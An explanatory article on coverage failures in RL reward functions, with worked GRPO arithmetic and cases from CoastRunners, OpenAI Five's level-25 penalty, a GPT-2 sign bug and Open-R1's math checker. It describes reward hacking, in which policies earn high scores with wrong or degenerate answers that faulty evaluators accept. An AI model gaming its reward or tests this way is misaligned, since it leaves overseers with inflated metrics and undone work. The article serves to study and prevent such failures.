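# Reward-function coverage failures in reinforcement learning training

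## Reward functions, coverage, and why the evaluator is part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, a system attempts a task, a reward function gives the attempt a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. In a game, the score might be points or a win. For a language model learning mathematics or programming, it usually comes from a program that compares the final answer with an answer key or runs the submitted code against tests. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that this method now underpins most open reasoning models.

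Reward functions are mostly software, so they have bugs. Developers check a reward function on some set of attempts before training starts, but training then produces attempts unlike any in that set. A coverage failure is a defect that makes the reward function give wrong scores on inputs or code paths that training reaches but testing did not. The usual symptom is that reward rises while the intended skill stalls or declines.

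### One exercise and its evaluator

Take a small coding exercise: write a Python function that returns the largest number in a list. The *policy* is the model in training, seen as a rule that gives each possible program some probability of being its answer. One complete attempt, here one submitted program, is a *rollout*. Whatever produces the score is the *evaluator*. It can be a program, a test suite, a reward model trained to predict human ratings, or a language model acting as judge, and when its score drives training it is the reward function. For this exercise five lines will do:

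```python
def score(program):
    for numbers in [[3, 8, 5], [2, 2], [7]]:
        if program(numbers) != max(numbers):
            return 0
    return 1
```

Python's built-in `max` plays the part of the *reference solution* (also called the gold solution), the answer known to be correct.

Beginners often write a program that sets "largest so far" to zero, then goes through the list and replaces that value whenever it finds a larger number. The program correctly returns 8 for the list 3, 8, 5, but it returns 0 for the list −4, −2, where the correct answer is −2. None of the evaluator's three lists consists only of negative numbers, so the program scores 1. This is a *false acceptance*, an incorrect solution that earns the reward. The opposite error, a *false rejection*, would occur if the evaluator had a time limit and failed a correct program because the machine was busy.

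*Measured reward* is the evaluator's average score over many rollouts. *True performance* is how well the policy does the intended task according to a better evaluator, such as one that also tests a few hundred random lists that include negative numbers. If 60% of the policy's programs are correct and another 30% wrongly start from zero but still pass, measured reward is 90% and true performance is 60%, which can't be calculated from measured reward alone.

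### From scores to training: GRPO

A common training algorithm for language models is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to a paper called DeepSeekMath. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break it into four steps. The algorithm samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt. The evaluator scores each of them. The algorithm then compares each score with the rest of the group, and finally it changes the model's parameters to make the better-than-average rollouts more probable and the others less so. The result of the comparison is called the advantage:

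A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the rollout's score, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group.

Suppose the policy writes eight programs for the exercise and they score 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √0.1875 = 0.433. A program's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so each accepted program has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each rejected program has (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update pushes each program's probability up or down in proportion to its advantage.

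If one of the two accepted programs starts from zero, it also has an advantage of +1.73, because no term in the formula could differ between the two programs. Gupta and Joshi write that GRPO amplifies whatever the evaluator accepts, including false positives.

When all eight scores are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal, which *RePO* (2025) notes is common on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) When only one rollout in eight succeeds, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +1.73 each when two succeed, so rarer successes get more weight. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division by the standard deviation, because the division favours questions whose scores hardly vary. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that this change puts less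 weight on hard questions with only a few correct answers, where the signal may be most valuable. With the division in place, a single wrong answer that the evaluator accepts on a hard question gets the same large advantage as a single correct one.

### Coverage of inputs and coverage of code paths

The programmer who wrote the five-line evaluator would probably test it. Two obvious checks are a correct program, which should score 1, and a program that always returns the first element of the list, which should score 0. The evaluator scores both correctly. Together they execute all five lines, including both return statements, so a test coverage tool would report 100%. But the start-from-zero program still scores 1, and the checks missed this because neither used a program whose only fault shows up on negative numbers.

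*Input coverage* is the range of inputs on which someone has compared the evaluator's verdict with the right one. These inputs are the policy's answers and anything that accompanies the task, such as an answer key. *Code-path coverage* is the set of paths through the evaluator's code that the checks have executed.

Good input coverage does not guarantee good code-path coverage either. If a submitted program crashes, the five-line evaluator crashes with it and may halt the training run, so the programmer adds an exception handler that returns a fixed score. Testing the evaluator on ten thousand varied programs, both correct and incorrect, would exercise the comparison thoroughly, but if none of them crashed, the handler would never run. If the fixed score were wrong, the evaluator would first return it during training.

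A checker can run the same line of code on two wrong answers and reject one but accept the other. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four checkers for mathematical answers by rewriting known answers in ways that either preserved or changed their meaning, so the right verdict was known without a human judge. One of the checkers compares numbers with a relative tolerance of 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, because an error of one is then within the tolerance. A test set of small numbers would run the comparison many times without finding the fault. Nor can the threshold be seen from the overall false acceptance rate on off-by-one answers, which was 16.0% of 1,287 cases.

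The same checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the rewritten correct answers that it was supposed to handle, because it could not parse them. Xin counts these failures separately from rejections, since otherwise a checker that crashed on every wrong answer would appear to reject them perfectly. Xin did not train any models, so the audit shows where the faults are but not how much they would harm a model.

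### Coverage failure and reward hacking

A coverage failure is a fault in an evaluator and in how people tested it. *Reward hacking* is behavior in which a policy earns a high score without doing the intended task. The two often occur together, as when a policy learns to submit start-from-zero programs, but either can occur alone.

In the best-known case of reward hacking, the scorer worked as written, but the score was a poor measure of the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which awards points for hitting targets along the route but doesn't directly reward progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats, and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored on average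 20% more than human players.

The boat race was arguably a coverage failure too, since OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race and had evidently not checked whether it did so for a boat going round in circles. The border between the two kinds of failure is not sharp, but in practice they need different repairs. Fixing a bug makes an evaluator do what its designers already intended, whereas the racing agent needed a different measure.

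False rejections provide easy examples of coverage failures without reward hacking. Xin found that whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of the false rejections by one widely used answer-checking library in its default setting. A full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one. The policy then loses reward for correct answers and may spend training time learning to leave out full stops. Another example is an evaluator that wrongly gives full marks to every answer on some task. All the advantages in the group are then zero, so GRPO does not reinforce any exploit, but the measured reward is too high. Reading transcripts for signs of cheating would not reveal either fault.

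### Why the evaluator belongs to the environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is everything outside the policy that responds to what the policy does. This includes the evaluator as well as the game or the computer that runs the code. The score is the only information about success that enters the update, and it depends on both the task and the evaluator's mistakes. If the evaluator gives a score of 1 to both a correct program and an incorrect start-from-zero program, the policy adapts to both scores in the same way.

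Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave this idea a formal shape. They begin with the standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states by taking actions and collects a reward in each state. To this they add a corruption function. Write Ṙ(s) for the true reward of state s, the one the designers intend, and R̂(s) for the reward the agent observes. Then

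R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

where C_s is whatever the reward channel does to the true reward in that state. In most states it does nothing. In a few it may turn 0 into 1, through a sensor error or a software bug. For the coding exercise, treat each submitted program as a state: C leaves the reward of nearly every program alone and changes the start-from-zero program's 0 into a 1. The agent chooses its actions from the history of states, actions and observed rewards. Ṙ appears nowhere in that history.

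Their first theorem is that if every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can be relied on. They measure an agent by its regret, the true reward it forgoes compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start, and prove that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to cancel the difference. The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way. But its true rewards in the two add up to a constant, so doing better in one means doing equally worse in the other.

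Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising because nobody thinks that all corruptions are equally possible. Their second theorem is more significant. It assumes that only a limited number of states are corrupt and that the environment is otherwise easy, with no traps and plenty of reward. An agent that maximises observed reward can still have nearly the worst possible regret, and so can one that treats observed reward merely as evidence and tries to infer the true reward. In the standard setup, an agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so if the observed reward is too high, no other observation contradicts it.

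An agent can recover a state's true reward if it can also observe that reward from another state known to be uncorrupted. It can also recover it by majority vote if it observes the reward from more than 2q other states, when at most q are corrupt. A second test suite, written independently and run on the same programs, provides a limited version of this cross-check.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved a counterpart for language models. For an evaluator that accepts every correct answer and perhaps some wrong ones, they compare the case where everything it accepts is correct with the case where some of it is wrong. With the same starting model and random choices, the policy samples the same answers, the evaluator returns the same scores, and the algorithm makes the same updates, so the complete training records are identical. A monitor restricted to the record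 therefore cannot reliably determine whether the evaluator accepts wrong answers, however elaborate its analysis of rewards, probabilities and gradients. The result applies only to monitors with no other source of information. A programmer who reads the start-from-zero program will quickly spot the mistake because they know what "largest" means, which is not in the record.

### How training changes the error rate

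Evaluator errors can cause serious problems in training even if a developer samples answers from the model beforehand, grades them by hand, and finds that the evaluator accepts only 1% of the wrong ones. A simple calculation shows how this can happen.

The calculation uses multiplicative updates, which Rad and colleagues derive for training that rewards high advantage and penalizes moving away from the current policy. Each update multiplies the probability of an answer by e^(ηA), where A is the answer's advantage and η is the step size, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. Two answers with the same score have the same advantage, so each update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves the ratio between them unchanged.

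Suppose that on an easy task, 20% of the policy's answers are correct, 1% are wrong but accepted, and 79% are wrong and rejected. On a hard task, suppose 0.1% are correct, 1% are wrong but accepted, and 98.9% are wrong and rejected. The table shows how these shares change as training repeatedly doubles the weight of accepted answers relative to rejected ones.

| Task | Stage | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Wrong and rejected | Measured reward |
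|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Start | 20% | 1% | 79% | 21% |
| Easy | 5 doublings | 85.2% | 4.3% | 10.5% | 89.5% |
| Easy | 10 doublings | 94.9% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Easy | Limit | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% | 100% |
| Hard | Start | 0.1% | 1% | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Hard | 5 doublings | 2.4% | 23.9% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| Hard | 10 doublings | 8.4% | 83.6% | 8.1% | 91.9% |
| Hard | Limit | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0% | 100% |

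Both runs finish with a perfect measured reward, but the policy is right about 95% of the time on the easy task (a ratio of 20 to 1, or 20/21) and about 9% of the time on the hard task (0.1 to 1, or 1/11).

The hand-graded sample would not have revealed the difference. Before training, the evaluator accepts 1.25% of wrong answers (1 in 80) on the easy task and about 1.0% on the hard one, so it looks slightly more reliable on the hard task. By the end of training, it accepts every wrong answer the policy still gives on both tasks. Its code hasn't changed, but training has removed the wrong answers it used to reject. In this model, the outcome depends on the ratio of correct answers to wrong-but-accepted ones, which falls as tasks get harder even when the evaluator stays equally good. True performance on the hard task still rises from 0.1% to 9.1%, so a developer who checked only for improvement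 could miss the problem.

At the start of the hard run, with eight rollouts per group, about 92% of groups contain no accepted answer and provide no training signal. About 7.7% contain a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts, and only 0.8% contain a correct one, so most of the early training signal reinforces the error.

Fixed ratios are a simplification, and real training can favour the error more strongly. Moya and colleagues analyse a policy with one answer of each kind and a separate adjustable parameter for each. Under ordinary gradient updates, the more probable accepted answer gains on the other, so the error's tenfold lead on the hard task would widen. Rad and colleagues find the same "winner takes all" drift in their model of plain GRPO without the penalty. Among equally rewarded ways of answering, the one that starts out most probable eventually displaces the rest. An error could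 therefore win even on the easy task. If the 20% of answers that are correct were spread evenly over 25 methods, each method would have a probability of 0.8%, and a single wrong method at 1% would be more probable than any of them. Real networks share parameters between answers, so neither model predicts what a particular run will do.

Moya and colleagues also found a large change in the ratio of correct answers to wrong but accepted ones in another experiment. They trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with an evaluator that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except at the end. They first trained the model on examples that were 30% correct, 30% wrong but acceptable to the evaluator, and 40% unacceptable. If the ratio had stayed fixed, about half of the final answers would have been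 correct. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the evaluator accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The hint made the error unusually easy to find, so the size of this drop is a poor guide to ordinary tasks. Still, the experiment shows that training can replace correct answers with wrong ones that earn the same reward.

A policy can learn to exploit evaluator errors tied to some feature of the answer, but only if it already produces that feature now and then, because an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero under these updates. Errors that occur at random, whatever the answer, mainly weaken the training signal, because the policy cannot learn to produce them.

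In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found that an evaluator's initial error rate did not hold during training. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers. The evaluator accepted any answer close enough to the right one, and by about step 50 its false acceptance rate had risen to nearly 1. Almost every rollout then scored 1, the advantages shrank towards zero, and learning stalled.

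Gupta and Joshi found in their survey that nearly all published error rates for evaluators come from fixed sets of answers. They cite one evaluator, working without an answer key, that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. For evaluators with an answer key, they treat such a change in error rates as a hypothesis because there is little evidence outside controlled experiments. They recommend measuring how often the evaluator accepts wrong answers and rejects correct ones, using the policy's own answers at the start and end of training. A developer can also audit the evaluator during the run.

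## A Dota 2 agent that was penalised for reaching level 25

In June 2018 OpenAI announced that OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, had begun to beat amateur teams at the video game Dota 2. OpenAI (2018) also mentioned several bugs it had since fixed, including one that gave the agent "a large negative reward for reaching level 25". The bug was in a rarely used path through the reward code, and the agent had won its matches despite it.

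### The agent and its reward

In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Heroes collect gold, which buys equipment, and experience, which raises their level and makes them stronger. An average game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five chose an action every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, which comes to about 20,000 decisions per hero in a game of that length.

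The networks learned entirely by playing against themselves, with 80% of games against the current version and 20% against earlier ones. They played 180 years' worth of games a day, or about 2.1 million rollouts at 45 minutes each. OpenAI trained them with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. PPO uses a value function, which is a learned prediction of future rewards, instead of GRPO's group average.

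A single win or loss gives little feedback on 20,000 decisions, so OpenAI used a *shaped* reward, which also rewards intermediate results that human players track, such as net worth, kills, deaths and assists. A team member, dfarhi (2018), published the weights that summer in *Dota Reward Function*. They include 0.002 for each unit of experience, 0.006 for each unit of gold, −1 for dying and a total of 10 for winning. At every tick, the code adds up these signals into a score, and the hero's reward is the change since the previous tick. The code then subtracts the other team's average reward, so that the two teams cannot both gain by cooperating, and shares part of each hero's reward with its teammates.

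The list has no entry for a hero's level, so the penalty was evidently unintended. But a programmer who saw it in a log might not have recognised it as a mistake, because some of the intended weights look odd too. Killing an enemy hero, for instance, has a weight of −0.6. The designers wanted to offset part of the large reward the agent already gets for the gold and experience from a kill.

OpenAI did not explain how the penalty arose. One guess is that the game reported experience differently at the top level. If the counter had dropped to zero there, a hero with 34,400 units of experience would have lost 0.002 × 34,400 = 68.8 units of reward in one tick, nearly seven times the reward for a win. In that case, a sensible formula would have produced the penalty by accident.

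### What the penalty could have done to play

OpenAI published a chart comparing a training run of the code that had beaten the amateurs with a run after it fixed "a number of bugs". Those bugs included rare crashes during training and the level-25 penalty, so the penalty's effect cannot be isolated from the comparison. OpenAI concluded that "it's possible to beat good humans while still hiding serious bugs".

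It did not report the size of the penalty, how often heroes reached level 25, or whether the agent learned to avoid doing so. Any account of how the agent responded is therefore inference, though the training method suggests what to expect.

PPO in this setup favours actions that lead to a high *discounted* sum of future rewards. A reward k decisions ahead is multiplied by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, is slightly less than 1. A penalty of size P at level 25 therefore lowers the value of a decision made k steps earlier by γ^k P. OpenAI raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during the run, and gives the half-lives as 46 seconds and five minutes. At the lower setting, 0.998^k falls to one half at k = 346, and 346 decisions at 7.5 a second take 46 seconds. The table shows how much of the penalty would count against a decision made some time before the hero reached level 25.

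| Time before level 25 | γ = 0.998 | γ = 0.9997 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 40% | 87% |
| 5 minutes | 1.1% | 50% |
| 10 minutes | 0.01% | 25% |
| 20 minutes | practically 0% | 6% |

OpenAI raised the discount factor γ so that the agent would plan further ahead. The increase would also have made the penalty count against decisions made ten minutes before level 25, rather than only those in the last few minutes, even though the game might still end before anyone reached that level.

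A penalty affects earlier decisions largely through the value function. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a later version of the system that trained on segments of about half a minute of play. In such a system, a penalty ten minutes away can influence a decision only if the value function has learned to predict it.

An agent that expected the penalty could have kept a hero away from fights, left the experience to teammates, or tried to finish the game early. OpenAI Five did win quickly. Berner and colleagues list four games against human teams on 6 June 2018, which lasted between 15 and 32 minutes. These games are weak evidence that the penalty affected its play, because Berner and colleagues describe the same risky style, with wins in under 20 minutes, early in the training run that began on 30 June, after OpenAI had disclosed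 the bug and presumably fixed it.

Subtracting the other team's average would also have weakened the penalty's effect. If all ten heroes reached level 25 at about the same time, the penalties would have nearly cancelled. If only one did, each of its five opponents would have received a bonus equal to a fifth of the penalty. So the agent would mainly have learned not to reach level 25 before the other side. That is a milder distortion than learning to avoid level 25 altogether, but still a strange one, because higher levels are an advantage in the game.

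### The chance of missing a rare branch

Level 25 was the highest level in the game in 2018. A later update raised the maximum to 30, according to the gaming site Mein-MMO. The last levels take the longest to earn. In a later version of the game, a hero needs 240 experience points to reach level 2 and 34,400 to reach level 25, according to Dota 2 Wiki's *Experience points*. A hero at level 18 has about half of that total. Short games would therefore seldom run the faulty code, and a developer who watched the agent win in 20 minutes would probably never see the fault.

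Suppose that a branch of the reward code runs in a fraction p of games. If games are independent, the probability that N test games all miss it is

(1 − p)^N

If each game has a 0.1% chance of executing the branch, a developer who tests the code on 500 games has a 0.999^500, or about 61%, chance of never executing it. In a million training games, the branch will run about 1,000 times, and at OpenAI Five's rate of play, a million games took less than half a day.

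The formula also shows how often the branch could still run after a test in which it never ran. The chance of the branch not running in N games falls to 5% when (1 − p)^N = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/N. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: if something has not happened in N independent trials, its rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. If the branch never runs in 500 test games, it could still run in 0.6% of games, or 6,000 times in a million. To be equally confident that it runs less than once in a million games, the developer would need three million test games in which it never runs, more than a full day of OpenAI Five's training.

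The rule assumes that test games resemble training games. OpenAI's test games differed somewhat from its training games, because it randomised the heroes' health, speed and starting level only during training. A hero that starts at a higher level needs less experience to reach level 25. p also changes as the policy learns. If the agent learned to avoid level 25, the faulty code would have run less and less often, and a developer who sampled games late in the run would have been less likely to find it than one who sampled earlier.

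Even if a test game executes the branch, somebody still has to look at the reward to notice the error. Berner and colleagues measured their agent's skill by playing it against a pool of earlier agents, with 750 games for each logged version. The rating depended only on who won, so a wrong reward would not have changed it, even if several heroes had reached level 25 in those games.

Running more random games is an inefficient way to find such a fault. A developer can instead place a hero one experience point short of level 25, award the point, and check the reward. This test takes seconds, but the developer has to think of testing level 25. The same is true of other code that rarely runs, such as the code that returns a default score when an answer checker cannot read an answer key.

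### A sign error that affected every input

A year later OpenAI researchers described a reward bug at the other extreme. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained the language model GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy tone. People picked the best of four continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy was then trained on the reward

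R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x))

Here x is the passage, y the continuation and r the reward model's score. The last term, known as the KL penalty, compares the probability of the continuation under the policy, π, with its probability under the original model, ρ. It lowers the reward when the policy drifts away from ordinary text, and the constant β controls by how much.

While reorganising the code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy learned to produce the lowest-rated text while still writing natural English. Raters had been instructed to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, so the policy soon produced only such text, however innocent the passage.

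A training run in this work had two million rollouts, and the sign error affected every one, so p is 1 in the formula for missing a branch and the chance of missing the error is zero after a single test. Anyone who read one continuation from late in the run would have known something was wrong, but the researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving human labellers something like the cord that lets Toyota's factory workers halt a production line. This would have worked well for the sign error, whose effects were plain in the text, but someone watching OpenAI Five win would have had no reason to stop training.

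### Whether the Dota result shows that reward errors are survivable

In *Jsevillamol's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, Jaime Sevilla (Jsevillamol, 2021) presented the level-25 bug as some evidence against a common view that goals are brittle and that optimisation magnifies even small mistakes in specifying them. OpenAI Five had performed well with a seriously buggy reward function. Sevilla called the example "hardly conclusive" and asked for more examples.

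The obvious objection is that this error affected very few states. A hero can reach level 25 at most once in a game, so even if every game had gone that far, the penalty would have fallen on about one decision in 20,000. Everywhere else, the agent was still rewarded for gaining gold, destroying towers and winning. The brittleness argument usually concerns a reward that measures the wrong thing throughout the task, as in the CoastRunners boat race.

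It also matters that the error was a penalty. An agent can respond to a false penalty by avoiding the penalised state, and it then loses only what it could have gained there. Dota players can win without reaching level 25. A large bonus for reaching level 25 would instead have given the agent a reason to prolong games and gather experience when it could have been winning. The Dota result is no evidence that training would have survived such a bonus, even though the bonus would have affected the same few states.

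Some of the evidence favours Sevilla. In a small experiment, Berner and colleagues removed the shaped rewards and rewarded the agent only for the result of the game. It learned much more slowly, but still reached a skill rating of 155, against about 100 for a hand-written program. Training evidently did not depend on setting every weight exactly right. But a reward based only on winning is correct in every game, so the experiment did not test whether the agent could tolerate an incorrect shaped reward.

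The June matches were a poor test of late play, where the penalty applied. In the major matches that Berner and colleagues list up to the end of August 2018, OpenAI Five's seven wins each took less than 32 minutes and its five losses each took more than 35. The penalty is not a good explanation for the losses, because they came after OpenAI had disclosed the bug, and long games may be the ones in which the opponents were strong. But the losses do show that quick wins over amateurs were little evidence of how well the agent played late in a game.

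Sevilla proposed deliberately distorting a reward function to see how much distortion it takes before an agent behaves badly. The experiment would need to vary the size of the error separately from the share of states it affects, since the level-25 penalty was large but rare.

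## A mathematics checker that gave full marks when it could not read the answer key

In early 2025, Hugging Face was building Open-R1, an open-source reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Its reward function for mathematics had a branch that gave every answer a score of 1 when the code could not read the answer key. Unlike the level-25 penalty in Dota 2, which appeared only in long games, this branch ran whenever training drew a task with an unreadable key. It printed a message each time, yet it stayed in the code until the end of March.

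### How the checker worked

The function, `accuracy_reward`, first parses the reference answer, which means turning its text into a mathematical object. It then parses the policy's answer and checks whether the two objects are equal, so that 1/2 and 0.5 can match. In outline:

```python
def accuracy_reward(answer, reference):
    key = parse(reference)
    if key is None:
        return 1.0    # the key is unreadable
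    return float(verify(parse(answer), key))
```

A comment in the original code explained the 1.0: "we reward 1 to skip this example". All the rollouts in a GRPO group share one reference, so if it is unreadable they all score 1, and the policy learns nothing from a group of equal scores. But a score of 0 or 0.5 would have done the same, and the training log still averaged these 1s in with the genuine scores.

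Early on, the user agulati18 warned in *Solution for Potential Inflation of Reward Metrics for Unparseable Go…* that the default inflated the reported metric, and proposed a "neutral" 0.5 instead. Another user doubted that 0.5 was neutral and wanted to leave out tasks with unreadable keys. agulati18 objected that this would introduce its own bias, because if harder tasks are more likely to have unreadable keys, dropping them makes the policy look better than it is. Hugging Face did not adopt the proposal.

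On 12 March 2025 a second user reported in *Fail to parse gold solution* (Lynnzake, 2025) that the message about unreadable keys kept appearing while a small Qwen model trained on a standard mathematics dataset. Another user printed what the reward function received and found that the `solution` field was an empty string, although the right answer was in a field called `answer`. A third suspected that the cause was a trainer setting that removes columns marked as unused. If every key arrives empty, all answers score 1, the log shows 100% from the first step, and the policy doesn't change. The users in the thread treated the message as the problem, and none of them objected to the score of 1.

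### The repair

lewtun (2025), in *Fix accuracy reward for math*, proposed a repair on 31 March, and Hugging Face merged it the next day. It made three changes. An unreadable key now produced `None`, Python's value for "nothing here", in place of 1. The parser had looked only for LaTeX, the notation used to typeset mathematics, so it could not read a key that consisted of a plain number such as "6"; now it could. And the comparison had received its two arguments, the answer and the reference, in the wrong order.

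The function could fail on an answer key as simple as a plain whole number, but tests on difficult fractions and square roots, all properly typeset, would have found nothing wrong. The fix included a test that submits a wrong answer to a key without LaTeX. The old code failed this test because it gave the wrong answer a score of 1. lewtun wrote that the default "seems counterintuitive to me" and warned that reward curves could start high only because the code could not read the keys. A reviewer asked whether the team should also filter out examples with unreadable keys before training.

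Hugging Face's general training library, TRL, has a function of the same name. *Reward Functions*, in the documentation for version 0.25.0, describes a different fallback, which compares the two answers as normalised text if the function cannot parse them. That can reject a correct answer written in another form, but it doesn't award unearned marks. In the later documentation, the function returns `None` for an unreadable key so that the trainer skips the task.

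Returning `None` only partly skips a task. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* leaves `None` out of the logged average for the individual reward function, but counts it as 0 in the logged "reward", which adds up all the reward functions. The two logged values can therefore differ. The trainer issues a warning when no reward function returns a score for a task.

### What the default does to the log and to learning

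Suppose that the code cannot read 10% of the keys and that the policy answers 30% of the remaining tasks correctly. With the old default, the log shows

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37

or 37%. The error also flattens the curve. If the policy improves from 30% to 50%, the log rises from 37% to 55%, a gain of 18 points where the real one was 20.

The table compares the possible defaults. The last column assumes an algorithm that subtracts the mean of the whole batch, instead of the group's, and divides by the batch's standard deviation.

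| Score when the key is unreadable | Logged accuracy | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage with batch-wide mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0 | +1.30 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0 | +0.41 |
| 0 | 27% | 0 | −0.61 |
| Left out | 30% | none | none |

agulati18's objection to leaving tasks out is sound, but it does not favour 0.5. If the tasks with unreadable keys are hard and the policy would get only 10% of them right, its accuracy on all tasks is 28%. Leaving them out overstates this by two points and a score of 0.5 by four. A log with two numbers, the accuracy on readable tasks and the share of unreadable ones, avoids having to choose.

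For GRPO, the main damage is the inflated log and the computing time wasted on rollouts that contribute nothing to learning. If advantages were computed against a batch-wide mean, the old default would also affect learning. Every answer to a task with an unreadable key, right or wrong, would have an advantage of +1.30, the same as a correct answer elsewhere. Over many samples their effects tend to cancel out, since a reward that is the same for all answers favours none of them, but in any one batch they reinforce whatever the policy happened to write. PPO would have a similar problem until its value function had learned which tasks always give a reward of 1.

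TRL offers a milder form of batch-wide normalisation. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* explains that this option still subtracts the group's mean but divides by the batch's standard deviation. Answers to the unreadable tasks still have zero advantage. The extra 1s raise the standard deviation from 0.458 to 0.483, so all the other advantages shrink by about 5%, which hardly matters.

A second reward function can cause trouble even under plain GRPO. Developers often add a reward for correct format to the one for the correct answer. When the checker cannot read the answer key, all rollouts get the same accuracy score and differ only in their format scores. If one rollout in eight breaks the format, its advantage is −2.65, as large as the +2.65 that a single success in eight would receive. On those tasks, training then rewards only format. Returning `None` for accuracy does not prevent this, because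 the format scores still count.

All of this depends on the policy's answer having no effect on whether the key is readable. If the function had also given full marks whenever it could not read the *answer*, one garbled rollout in a group of failures would have had an advantage of +2.65, and the policy could have learned to write garbled answers.

TRL logs the fraction of groups whose scores are all equal, but this would not clearly reveal the fault. If the policy had a 30% chance of correctly answering each task with a readable key, about 6% of the groups of eight for those tasks would have equal scores, nearly all because every answer was wrong. With 10% of keys unreadable, the logged fraction would be about 15%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which produces many more equal groups, so 15% would not look unusual. A more direct check is to submit an obviously wrong answer to every task before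 training. The mean score should be 0%, but here it would be 10%.

### When the reward is also the reported score

The inflated log misled people because the same function produced both the reward and the number they read as accuracy. This arrangement is common. One of the examples in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation logs the mean reward as "accuracy". A change to NVIDIA's training library NeMo RL, *fix* (alexandery-nvidia, 2025), set "validation accuracy" to the mean reward so that the metric could handle rewards outside the range from 0 to 1. Any error in such a function affects the reward and the reported accuracy in the same way, so comparing them will not reveal it.

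The function usually has a third job, finding the final answer in a page of reasoning. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the choice of extraction method can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

A small experiment from 2026 separated the three jobs. It used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 school-level math word problems from GSM8K. The prompt asked for the final answer inside a pair of tags. In one run, the reward depended only on whether the tags were present, and a separate measure took the last number in the text as the answer.

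| Training step | Correct last number | Correct format (the reward) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.228 | 0.438 |
| 20 | 0.060 | 0.968 |
| 40 | 0.037 | 0.998 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 1.000 |

The reward curve looks ideal, but the model has lost nearly all of its ability to solve the problems. The experimenter's explanation was that once nearly all rollouts have the right format, the advantages vanish and nothing protects accuracy. That can't be the full explanation, because most of the accuracy was lost in the first 20 steps, while format was still improving. Perhaps the model learned to go straight to the tags without working out the problem. When the reward combined accuracy and format with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, format rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and last-number accuracy rose from 0.258 to 0.325.

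The experiment also compared three ways of finding the answer. The lenient method accepted the right number anywhere in the text, the strict method searched only inside the tags, and the third took the last number. Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, was used to identify the true final answer in 500 rollouts. Its labels had matched a person's on 48 of 50. By its labels, 140 rollouts were right and 360 were wrong.

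| Method | False acceptances (of 360) | False rejections (of 140) |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 57 | 5 |
| Last number | 5 | 12 |
| Strict tags | 2 | 96 |

The last-number method was clearly the most accurate of the three, but it produced the worst model when each method was used as the accuracy reward in a separate training run. The language-model judge graded each trained model on 50 test problems, with the model always choosing its most probable next word. The untrained model scored 0.460, and the models trained with the lenient, strict and last-number rewards scored 0.460, 0.480 and 0.320, respectively.

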